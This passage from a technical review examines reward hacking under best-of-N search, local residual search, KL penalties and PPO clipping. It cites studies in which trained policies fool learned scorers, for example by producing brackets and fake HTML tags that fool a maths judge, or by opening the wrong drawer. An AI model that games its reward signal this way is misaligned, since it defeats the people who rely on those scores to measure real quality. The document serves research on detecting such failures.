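In about 71% of cases, a problem showed the hacking pattern: its correct answers had the higher average score, and its wrong answers had the larger variance. Yet accuracy over all problems kept rising. With the smallest Skywork model, it rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192. On the subset of problems where hacking occurred, accuracy stayed between 15.7% and 16.3% from N = 32 to N = 512, then fell to 3.7% at N = 8,192. The researchers chose that subset because accuracy fell on it, so the size of the drop is weak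 evidence about a typical problem. But a test on those problems that stopped at N = 512 would have produced a flat curve, and averaging over all problems would have hidden the drop at any N.

### When best-of-N must eventually fail

Khalaf and colleagues reach the same four shapes without assuming that answers are either right or wrong. They give each of the base policy's outputs a rank u by learned reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and treat true reward as a function r(u). If there are no ties, the winner's rank has the density N·u^(N−1) derived earlier.

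Their theorem, that average true reward turns at most once, covers any search with a single strength parameter, such as N, that meets these conditions:

- Increasing the parameter shifts probability steadily towards higher ranks. For best-of-N, the ratio of the densities at a larger N₂ and a smaller N₁ is (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁), which increases with u.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter is continuous and increases with rank. For best-of-N, it is 1/N + log u.
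- True reward is bounded and non-negative.

The theorem is too broad as stated. The scorer that adds 10 points to one output in a thousand makes true reward rise, fall and rise again, even if quality is bounded by capping it at some extreme value. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if r(u) itself turns at most once as rank increases. A scorer with several separate kinds of error may not meet that condition, so a curve that has turned once can turn again.

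If true reward falls as rank approaches 1, the top of the ranking, best-of-N must eventually lower average true reward as N grows, and if true reward rises there, best-of-N must eventually raise it. Hacking is therefore inevitable when true reward falls among the highest-scoring outputs, but a scorer can be imperfect without having that flaw.

Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of r(u) at the bottom of the ranking to tell whether true reward first rises or falls as samples are added. This slope can mislead. If true reward peaks at the tenth percentile and then falls, the slope at the bottom is positive, but drawing a second sample already lowers average true reward. The covariance between true reward and rank is a more direct test, because going from one sample to two changes average true reward by exactly twice that covariance. A scorer can pass this test easily and still be wrong about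 the top outputs, since the highest ranks contribute very little to a covariance over all outputs.

How soon true reward falls depends on how much of the ranking the flaw covers. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made true reward fall as the score rose, but only among the highest-scoring responses. True reward under best-of-N eventually declined. When the flaw covered the top 5%, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards. At N = 50, the winner comes from the top 5% in 92% of searches. If the same kind of flaw covered only the top ten-thousandth of outputs, best-of-50 would select from it about once in 200 searches, and best-of-N would need about 6,900 samples to select from it half the time.

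## Searching only near the base policy's output

Many systems for robot control and image generation deliberately search a much smaller set of outputs than best-of-N could reach, considering only slight changes to one or a few of the base policy's outputs. Such a search can find a bad output with a high score only if one lies close to those starting outputs. This casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from a flat curve.

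### How local residual search works

Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An action is typically seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper. Each time the robot needs an action, a local residual search goes through four steps:

1. Take the base policy's action.
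2. Add small corrections to it, each of which gives one candidate.
3. Score the candidates with the learned reward.
4. Execute the candidate with the highest score.

In tests on a real robot, *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) sampled five actions from the base policy, fitted a Gaussian distribution to their movements and rotations, and drew 16 candidates from it. A verifier with 7 billion parameters then picked one. All 16 candidates used the majority gripper command from the five samples, so the search can't expose any flaw in how the verifier rates gripper commands. The Gaussian is also only as wide as the spread of the five samples, so the search is narrow where the base policy is confident, even if the verifier would score a more distant action higher.

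*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) guides its corrections with a verifier that outputs a score and a predicted direction toward a better action. The search draws each correction at random within a set angle of that direction. The correction's length is the absolute value of a Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 0.1. The team set this scale below the median gap between the policy's movement and an expert's, which was 0.17. Only about 9% of corrections are longer than 0.17.

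There are good reasons to search locally. Dai and colleagues trained their verifier on actions perturbed by similar amounts, so the search mostly stays where the verifier has training data. *SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to correct a frozen policy, and keeps the corrections local because learned value estimates can have sharp false peaks away from the training data. Engineers who search locally for this reason don't trust the reward further out, so a flat curve from their search is no evidence that the reward is reliable there.

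### Results with more candidates

Kwok and colleagues tested their verifier on 1,000 recorded situations by measuring how far its chosen action was from the expert's. With 64 candidates, the error was 21% lower than for the base policy's default action. An older scorer, V-GPS, cut the error by only 6%, and its choices got worse with more than eight candidates. They concluded that their verifier "remains robust to reward hacking".

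Both scorers chose from the same candidates, so this comparison is better evidence than a single curve would be. V-GPS's decline shows that the pool contained actions that a flawed scorer would overrate. But the pool may not have contained the actions that the verifier would overrate. The test also measured distance to the expert's action, which the team had used to label the verifier's training data. And the 64 candidates came directly from the base policy, while the robot chose among draws from the fitted Gaussian.

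The published success rates could not have shown a decline in performance as the number of candidates grew. On the real robot, the team always used 16 candidates, and the robot succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for the base policy. In simulation, the team tried 8, 16 and 32 candidates and reported the best setting for each task.

Dai and colleagues plotted performance against the number of candidates on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row. With two of the three base policies, more candidates generally helped. At the best settings, the average number of tasks completed rose from 3.19 to 3.33 with one and from 3.61 to 3.84 with the other. With the third policy, performance went up and down as the pool grew. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy, which plans several movements at once, and the verifier, which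 scores only the first. Verifier errors or chance could produce the same pattern.

Local search also needs a scorer that can distinguish between very similar actions. Early in training, the RoVer verifier gave almost the same score to everything. The team suspected that a large frozen network was masking small differences between actions, and fixed the problem by adding a small network to amplify them. With the original verifier, the choice among nearby candidates would have been close to arbitrary, and the curve would probably have been flat.

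### The flatness that locality guarantees

Let S(a) be the probability that the robot succeeds if it executes action a, and let a₀ be the base action. Suppose that moving the action by some distance changes this probability by at most L per unit of distance, and that no correction c is longer than r. Then, whichever candidate the search picks,

|S(a₀ + c) − S(a₀)| ≤ L · |c| ≤ L · r.

The bound L · r does not depend on N or the learned reward, so it is the same for a perfect reward, a random one, and one that always prefers the worst candidate. It also holds for the average over many situations, as long as the same L and r apply to all of them.

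For example, suppose the probability of success changes by at most 0.5 per centimetre and corrections are at most 1 millimetre long. L · r is then 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the base policy succeeds 70% of the time, the search will succeed between 65% and 75% of the time at every N. A study would need nearly 1,400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting even the largest possible drop, from 70% to 65%. Dai and colleagues ran 10 trials per condition in their tests on a real robot.

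Gaussian corrections have no maximum length, but a similar bound holds with r replaced by the average length of the corrections that the search selects. That average can grow only slowly as more corrections are sampled, even if the longest one is always selected. If the corrections have the same spread in all six dimensions of movement and rotation, the longest of 1,000 is only about twice as long as a typical one.

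The limit on corrections excludes good actions as well as bad ones. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of assumption to bound the resulting loss. If the best action that the training data support is at distance D from the base action, staying within r loses at most L · (D − r). With D at 3 millimetres in the example above, the loss could be up to 10 points. It may be larger for a policy trained on few demonstrations. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) warns that good actions may then be far from what the policy proposes, and that a fixed limit can stop the robot from reaching them. Its method feeds the base action to a second network, which outputs the final action directly, so the size of the change can vary between situations.

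### When small movements matter

The bound is useful only if L is small, but contact between objects can make L very large. If a peg fits its hole with less than a millimetre to spare, a shift of 1 millimetre can turn certain success into certain failure. L is then at least 10 per centimetre, and the bound for 1-millimetre corrections is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that millimetres can decide whether a real robot succeeds. Staying close to the base action doesn't always prevent a fall in success. Bakshi and Bose saw a weak scorer do much worse than chance when choosing among noisy copies of a robot's base action.

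Averaged over many situations, success is usually less sensitive, because only some are close to such a threshold. In *PlanDiv*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation experiment that gives a rough estimate of this average sensitivity. Their policy forms several internal plans, then uses random noise to generate a short sequence of movements for each. From the same starting states, they changed only the noise, only the plan, or both, and checked whether the robot's success or failure changed. The last column is the share of changed outcomes divided by the distance moved.

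| What they changed | Distance moved (normalized units) | Outcomes that changed | Change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.041 | 7.2% | 1.76 |
| Plan only | 0.092 | 16.2% | 1.76 |
| Both | 0.108 | 18.8% | 1.74 |

New noise altered the planned movements in 72% of the states but the outcome in only 7%. The steady ratio suggests that, in this simulation, the average effect of a change was roughly proportional to its size. But these changes were random, and a search might favour changes in the directions that most easily turn success into failure. A changed outcome could also be either a new success or a new failure, so the net effect on success may be smaller than the table suggests. Each test altered only one decision, but a robot makes many decisions in a task, so small movements can add up.

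### Random and neighbourhood search for images

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared wide and local searches against the same scorers. A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. In their setup, the same pattern always produced the same image, so they could search for patterns that led to high-scoring images. They tried two main kinds of search:

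- Random search draws patterns from the whole noise distribution and keeps the best one, which makes it a form of best-of-N.
- Neighbourhood search starts from one random pattern, tries N others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best of them and repeats.

In the first experiments, the scorers were image classifiers that rated how clearly each picture showed the requested object. The team judged the results with FID, a measure of how closely a large set of generated images resembles real ones. FID worsens when the images are unrealistic or lack variety.

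With random search, FID eventually got worse as the search grew, while the Inception Score, another common quality measure, kept improving. Additional measurements suggested that the images were becoming more realistic individually but less varied as a set. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". They attribute it both to the classifiers, which score one image at a time and so can't detect repetition across a set, and to random search, which ranges over all possible noise. Neighbourhood search eased the problem, and trying more than about four neighbours at each step added little.

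Ma and colleagues see locality as a mitigation because a search that refines its candidates only slightly at each step is slower to overfit to the scorer's biases. This is a reasonable case for using neighbourhood search in a product, but locality is a confound when evaluating the scorer. The classifiers had the same blind spot in both searches, and the local search may have been slower to expose it.

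Two other results from the paper support the second reading. When neighbourhood search took larger steps with the same classifier, the loss of variety returned. FID began to worsen after about 1,000 evaluations of the image model, even though this setting had the best Inception Score of the three step sizes. When random search used FID itself to choose the images, it improved FID substantially. Wide search therefore exposed the classifiers' flaw sooner but was not harmful in itself.

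The paper's experiments with written prompts suggest that neighbourhood search also optimized the score less strongly. With ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the scorer, random search raised the average score from 0.97 to 1.58, while neighbourhood search raised it to 1.50. A separate language model graded the images out of 100, and the average grade was 84.3 without search, 87.1 after random search and 86.2 after neighbourhood search. Random search also led to higher grades than neighbourhood search when each of the other three scorers guided the search. The differences are small and come from only 200 prompts, but by these grades neighbourhood search produced slightly worse images than random search and prevented no visible harm.

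### Pools that run out of new outcomes

A search can also be narrow without any explicit limit, because the base policy keeps proposing much the same thing. Jang and colleagues measured success on 24 simulated kitchen tasks with up to 64 candidates per decision:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 48.4% |

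Their method, MG-Select, has no learned reward. It picks the action in which the robot policy is most confident, judged by how much the policy's predictions change when part of its input, such as the instruction, is hidden. The flat stretch from 4 to 64 candidates therefore can't be evidence that a learned reward is robust. The dip in the middle is small enough to be chance. Jang and colleagues note that policies trained on demonstrations often memorize them, so repeated samples converge on the same action.

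The table alone can't show whether the pool or the selector caused the plateau. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran every candidate from the same starting states and recorded whether the robot succeeded. A single candidate succeeded in 76% of states. With eight samples generated under the same plan, at least one succeeded in 86% of states, which is the most a perfect selector could have achieved. With eight different plans, that limit rose to 92%.

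If each sample had an independent 76% chance of success in every state, eight samples would contain a success more than 99.99% of the time. The real figure is much lower because the chance varies from state to state. In some states, the policy keeps producing minor variations of an approach that doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues point out that extra samples can never produce a success in such a state.

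Overoptimization requires candidate pools that contain both successes and failures, because only then can a bad scorer replace a success with a failure. Such pools can be rare. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot model that predicts an image of what each action will lead to. The study generated 16 candidates at each of 48 decision points and ran all of them. At 42 of the 48 points, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed. Choosing at random gave 68.9% success, and choosing perfectly gave 79.2%. These figures imply that a scorer that chose a failure whenever one was available would still have succeeded 66.7% of the time, only about 2 points below random choice.

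Those tests each changed a single decision, but the same team also used each of 17 scoring rules to choose among four candidates at every decision, across 24 tasks. Success ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% with no selection. Two of the rules measured only how sharp the predicted image was. Sharpness is very weak evidence of whether a robot will turn off a tap, but choosing by it left success at about 66%. The narrow pools may not be the only reason success changed so little, because some rules often gave every candidate the same score. One did so in 60% of decisions and another in 79%.

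Making the actions more varied does not necessarily fix this. When Yuan and colleagues picked more widely separated actions from each pool, a perfect selector did no better than before. Using different plans did help in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, probably because the plans were different ways of doing the task. A robustness test needs a pool of candidates with different outcomes, and actions that are far apart may still lead to the same outcome.

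Success rates can also hide a decline in the quality of the chosen actions when nearly every candidate fails. In one task in the study by Khattar and colleagues, a robot almost never managed to place a frying pan, whether it chose from 5 candidates or 75. Between 5 and 75 candidates, the faulty simulator's score for the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the error-free simulator's score for the same actions fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The decline can be obvious in success rates when the policy sometimes succeeds. In a task where the robot had to hand over a soda, which the team selected because it showed the effect, success fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75.

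## Penalties for leaving the base policy

When engineers train a model against a learned reward, they often subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from the base policy's. This is the most common form of anchoring, which means penalizing or limiting departure from the base policy. A strong enough penalty keeps a flawed scorer from doing much damage, so it can produce a flat curve regardless of the scorer's quality.

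### The penalized optimum

Training with the penalty maximizes

average learned reward − β · KL,

where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the base policy and β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of output y, r(y) is the output's learned reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an output the base policy can never produce stays impossible, however high its reward.

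*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025), a paper on training image generators, compares two outputs by dividing one's probability by the other's, which removes Z. At the optimum, this ratio is the base policy's ratio multiplied by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). In the invented example of the rambling answers, the ramble scores 0.4 more than a correct answer, but the second base policy gives a correct answer 600,000 times as often. The ramble therefore becomes more likely than a correct answer only when e^(0.4/β) exceeds 600,000, or when β is below about 0.03. The table shows the optimum for that base policy.

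| β | KL (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 6.6 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 13.8 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

Lowering the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes almost nothing, so a study that stopped there would report a flat curve. Lowering it slightly further ruins the policy. Best-of-N with 1,000 samples never got near this point because it can make an output at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

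Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar model, in which rare bad outputs score higher than good ones. On samples from the base policy, the scorer's average error is proportional to how often bad outputs occur, so the scorer looks well calibrated. Yet if the penalty is weak enough, the optimal policy produces almost only bad outputs.

### How far true reward can move

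The base policy pays no penalty, so the optimum must raise the average learned reward by at least β · KL to be worth choosing. That rise can't exceed the range of the learned reward, which gives

KL ≤ (highest learned reward − lowest learned reward) / β.

The same argument applies to any trained policy that does better than the base policy on the penalized objective, even if it is not optimal.

A second bound on the optimum's KL divergence is tighter when the penalty is strong. As 1/β rises from zero, KL grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the learned reward, which is at most R²/4 for a score with range R. Integrating gives KL ≤ R²/(8β²). For scores between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.02 nats once β reaches 2.5, whereas the first bound requires a β of at least 50.

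Pinsker's inequality turns this distance into a limit on true reward. For any event, such as completing a task,

|success rate after training − success rate before| ≤ √(KL/2).

| KL (nats) | Largest possible change in success |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 22 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 or more | no limit |

A policy held within 0.02 nats of the base policy therefore can't lose more than 10 points, whatever reward it was trained on. If the base policy succeeds 70% of the time, a study would need about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting even the largest possible drop. Many smaller studies would produce a flat curve with any scorer, as they would with very small corrections in a local search, so a flat curve is very weak evidence about the reward when the policy is held this close to the base.

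The limit applies to good rewards too. Under Aouad and colleagues' KL limit, which assumes Gaussian true rewards, even a perfect scorer could improve quality by at most 0.2 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

A run held close to the base policy tests how the scorer rates ordinary outputs. When β is very large, average true reward changes by about 1/β times the covariance between learned and true reward over the base policy's outputs. Rare outputs barely affect this covariance, as in the covariance test for best-of-N.

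Some experimental evidence also suggests that a large penalty hides differences between rewards. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy trained on it. A moderate penalty strengthened the rank correlation between the two, perhaps because training became more stable, but a large penalty weakened it. According to the paper, the correlation weakened because a large penalty dominates the later stages of training and stops the learned reward from rising.

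Pinsker's inequality gives a useful bound only when the KL divergence from the base policy is small, and that divergence must be measured over the whole output. If a robot's policy diverges by 0.02 nats at each of 75 decisions, the total is 1.5 nats over the episode, which allows an outcome's probability to change by up to 87 percentage points. Language-model training often reaches around 10 nats, where the inequality sets no limit on the change. This bound alone can't explain a flat curve at that divergence, so the measured KL matters more than whether a penalty was present.

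### Early stopping, or something more

Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, but varied it in one experiment with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score levelled off earlier when the penalty was larger. Policies at the same KL still had about the same gold score whatever the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training early. The gold score of a penalized run can therefore stay flat over many training steps because the policy has almost stopped moving away from the base policy.

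The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The theory predicts this, because the penalized optimum has the highest learned reward of any policy at its distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related criticism that restricting a policy to a smaller region still leaves it maximizing a faulty reward. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

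Later results are mixed. Coste and colleagues trained against single reward models after corrupting 25% of the preference labels. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but greatly reduced performance, which fits the early-stopping account. With cautious ensembles of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough to eliminate overoptimization, with no notable loss of performance.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from the penalty even though the runs with and without it both used early stopping. A judge model preferred the answers of a trained 3-billion-parameter model to reference answers 44.2% of the time without the penalty and 52.8% with it. For a model half that size, the rates were 21.7% and 27.6%. If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping,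 these gaps should be small. But Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for each model size and did not match the runs by KL, so the results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues.

### When the penalty protects

A penalty can help greatly when a scorer is easy to fool. Ackermann and colleagues also trained models to solve school mathematics problems. The judge, a small language model, saw the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, training reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5%. Unpenalized training produced piles of brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge.

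When a simple rule checked the answers instead, there was less to exploit. The penalty then reduced the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2% and made little difference to the larger one. The same penalty can therefore rescue training on a bad reward and hold back training on a good one, which brings their curves closer together.

The protection works because a scorer is usually most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, which often come from the base policy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this by checking whether each answer contained a token that their model of the reward's training data ruled out. On answers with no such token, the proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons. On answers with one, it agreed in only 58.1%, not much better than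 chance. These answers became more common as training went on.

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the base policy, whether the resulting outputs are familiar or unfamiliar. In a small demonstration by He and colleagues, a strong penalty kept training from raising even the learned reward. Such a run would show no overoptimization with almost any scorer.

A flat result with a penalty is evidence only about training with a penalty, which not all developers use. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

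### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty works only if a policy must diverge far from the base policy to reach extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition can fail when learned rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a high score falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that for any target score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

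The construction sets a high threshold t and changes the frequency of outputs that score above t to c/t. Because each of these outputs scores at least t, they raise the average learned reward by about c or more. If their probability under the base policy was q, the KL divergence from that policy is at most about (c/t) · log(c/(t·q)). When the learned reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, this bound shrinks to zero as t grows.

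Suppose the probability of a score above t under the base policy is 1/t³. Raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average learned reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.013 nats. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the success rate then changes by less than half a percentage point.

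Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart. The learned reward rises greatly, but the true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's. A chart of true reward alone would show this failure as a flat line.

They also prove that if the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, the penalized optimum can reach any level of true reward as the penalty weakens. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed on most samples. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average learned reward by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would strongly discourage it. But they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. They also think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and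 they prefer this explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues found.

### Harmful changes that need little KL

Bounded scores can't have heavy tails, but a policy can still produce rare harmful outputs much more often while staying close to the base policy. Raising the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a thousand requires a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. A limit of 0.02 nats allows it about once in 350 outputs, nearly 3,000 times as often as before. The average success rate would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, which most studies couldn't detect. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be for clumsy answers, but it isn't for a robot hitting someone.

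A common failure can also become more common while the success rate rises. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that uses eight frames of an attempt to estimate the probability that the robot followed the instruction. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled open the upper drawer instead, which the team calls a wrong-object failure.

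Over five training runs with Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. As a control, five more runs started from the same policy but used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is well within the margin of error. Distance from the initial policy can't explain the difference, because it was similar for both rewards. Across eight runs with each, the policies ended 2.46 nats per decision from the initial policy with Robometer and 2.33 with the completion measure.

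The success rate alone would have suggested that training on Robometer was going well. A second learned reward, RoboReward-8B, had the same problem: success rose by 5.9 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.6. In trials on a real robot, wrong-object failures occurred 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. Success was higher after either kind of training.

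The formula for the penalized optimum explains the pattern. When β is large, the logarithm of an outcome's frequency changes, per unit of 1/β, by

average score for that outcome − average score for all outcomes.

An outcome therefore becomes more common when it scores higher than the alternatives. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-object failures. These low-scoring failures had also made Robometer look accurate. It ranked a success above a failure in 85% of pairs, but above a wrong-object failure in only 54%.

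By the same rule, the success rate stays flat under weak optimization if successes score no higher than average, even if one kind of failure becomes more common. A flat success rate can hide a change in the kinds of failure.

A second task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the correct cube. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements, where a near-red decoy stood in the higher-scoring position. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. This is much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards.

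In the weak-optimization formula, β affects how fast an outcome changes but not the direction. A stronger penalty would therefore make wrong-object failures increase more slowly, but it would not make them decrease. In drawer runs from a different initial policy, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7 points at 0.46 nats per decision and by 3.8 points at 2.15 nats. Success rose by 1.1 and 8.4 points at the same distances, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the harm but lost most of the benefit.

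A moderate limit on KL would not necessarily have prevented the original result either. The smallest divergence that could produce both changes in the first drawer experiment is about 0.1 nats over a whole episode, less than the 0.19 nats that best-of-N can reach with only two samples. The actual policies moved much further from the base policy, presumably because many of their changes had little to do with which drawer opened.

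The main runs had no explicit penalty for leaving the initial policy, only a target for the size of each update. Luo and colleagues used one in a more restricted experiment, where training could change only how often a frozen policy used each of 24 noise patterns. Because the selector starts from equal use of all 24, it can never move more than log 24, or 3.2 nats. In the two penalized drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Training concentrated on the patterns with the highest scores, which mostly led to the wrong drawer. With task completion as the reward, the same kind of selector reached 54 and 58 successes.

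## Limits on step size and number of steps

Limiting the size of each update, like adding a penalty, can keep a search near the base policy. In Luo and colleagues' main drawer runs, a target for update size was the only restraint on training. Such a target limits each update, but the search's final distance from the base policy also depends on how many updates it makes and whether they go in the same direction.

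### More neighbours or more steps

In the image experiments of Ma and colleagues, neighbourhood search repeatedly moved to the best of several nearby noise patterns. If such a search takes ten steps of length 0.1, it can end at most 1.0 from its start, however many neighbours it tries at each step. It gets that far only if every step points the same way. If the directions are unrelated, distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the search ends about 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 away.

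Extra neighbours improve the choice of direction. Suppose the search space has 100 dimensions and the learned reward rises steadily along one of them. The best of 4 random neighbours moves about 0.010 in that direction, and the best of 400 moves about 0.029. After ten steps with 4 neighbours, the search has moved about 0.10 in the rewarded direction and is about 0.33 from the start. With 400 neighbours, it has moved about 0.29 in that direction and is about 0.42 from the start. Using a hundred times as many neighbours nearly triples the gain in learned reward but increases the distance by less than a third.

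If the nearest output that the scorer badly overrates is 1.5 away, adding neighbours will not bring it within reach. Fifteen steps of 0.1 in a straight line would reach it, but the search would need about 225 steps if their directions were unrelated. Ma and colleagues mainly increased the number of steps, which extends the search's reach. A study that fixed the number of steps and varied only the number of neighbours could produce a flat curve even with a badly flawed scorer. The bound L · r from local search still holds if r is the total movement rather than the length of one step.

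### The scale of a residual policy

In robotics, a common step cap is the scale factor of a residual policy. Engineers freeze the base policy and train a small network that adds a correction to each action:

action = base action + λ · correction.

Each component of the correction lies between −1 and 1, so λ limits how far any one action can move. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give 0.1 as a typical value of λ in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* and use values from 0.05 to 0.3.

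A small scale can limit improvement. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, compared several scales on eight simulated tasks. A large scale hurt performance early in training because the robot strayed too far from what the base policy could do. A small scale led to lower final performance, which they attribute to too little exploration. The reward was actual task success, so a flawed reward can't explain the shortfall. They recommend a scale of 0.5 for one benchmark and 0.1 for another, so how restrictive a given scale is can depend on the setting.

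A shortfall at a small scale may come from the critic rather than the cap. Residual training usually relies on a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. The critic receives only the sum of the base action and the correction, and the correction is a tiny part of it. Ma, Li and colleagues found that training with an ordinary critic failed almost completely on a peg-insertion task at every scale from 0.05 to 0.4. With layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, performance was good and stable across the whole range. A flat curve at a small scale may therefore come from a critic that can't detect the corrections. This explanation fits the results of Xiao and colleagues less well, because their critic already used layer normalization.

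A small cap also doesn't guarantee a small effect. Ma, Li and colleagues compared actions with and without the correction at one point in training on the peg task. The two sets were almost indistinguishable along the main direction in which actions varied, but the critic assigned clearly higher values to the corrected actions. Success eventually reached 100% with a scale of 0.1 and also with a scale of 0.2.

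Xiao and colleagues also tried sampling several corrections and using the one with the highest estimated value to compute the critic's training targets. With more than 20 samples, learning was much faster, but final performance was similar. The neighbourhood example predicts this, since more samples do not raise the cap. But their method also came close to perfect success on these tasks, so a lack of room for improvement could also explain the result.

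### Clipping in PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It collects a batch of actions from the current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. For each action, it tracks the ratio

ρ = new probability / old probability.

With the common limit of 0.2, PPO's objective stops increasing once ρ rises above 1.2 for an action that did better than expected, or falls below 0.8 for one that did worse.

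Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy past the limit, but the policy can still move past it. All actions share the same network weights, so an update that favours one action can push another past its limit. Clipping also has no effect on the first update of each batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1. A large learning rate can overshoot the limit in that update.

Even if every ratio stayed within its limit, the total change could be very large. After each batch, the updated policy becomes the new "old" policy, so the ratios multiply across batches. An output with a probability of one in a million could reach a probability of one half after 72 batches, since 1.2^72 is about 500,000. In language models, PPO usually clips each token separately. If every token in a 100-token answer became 1.2 times as likely, the whole answer would become about 80 million times as likely within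 a single batch.

A configured clipping limit may also have no effect. Ackermann and colleagues trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO, but made only one update per batch. Every ratio was therefore 1 at the time of the update, so their algorithm reduced to a plain policy-gradient method with no clipping.

### Learning rate and early stopping

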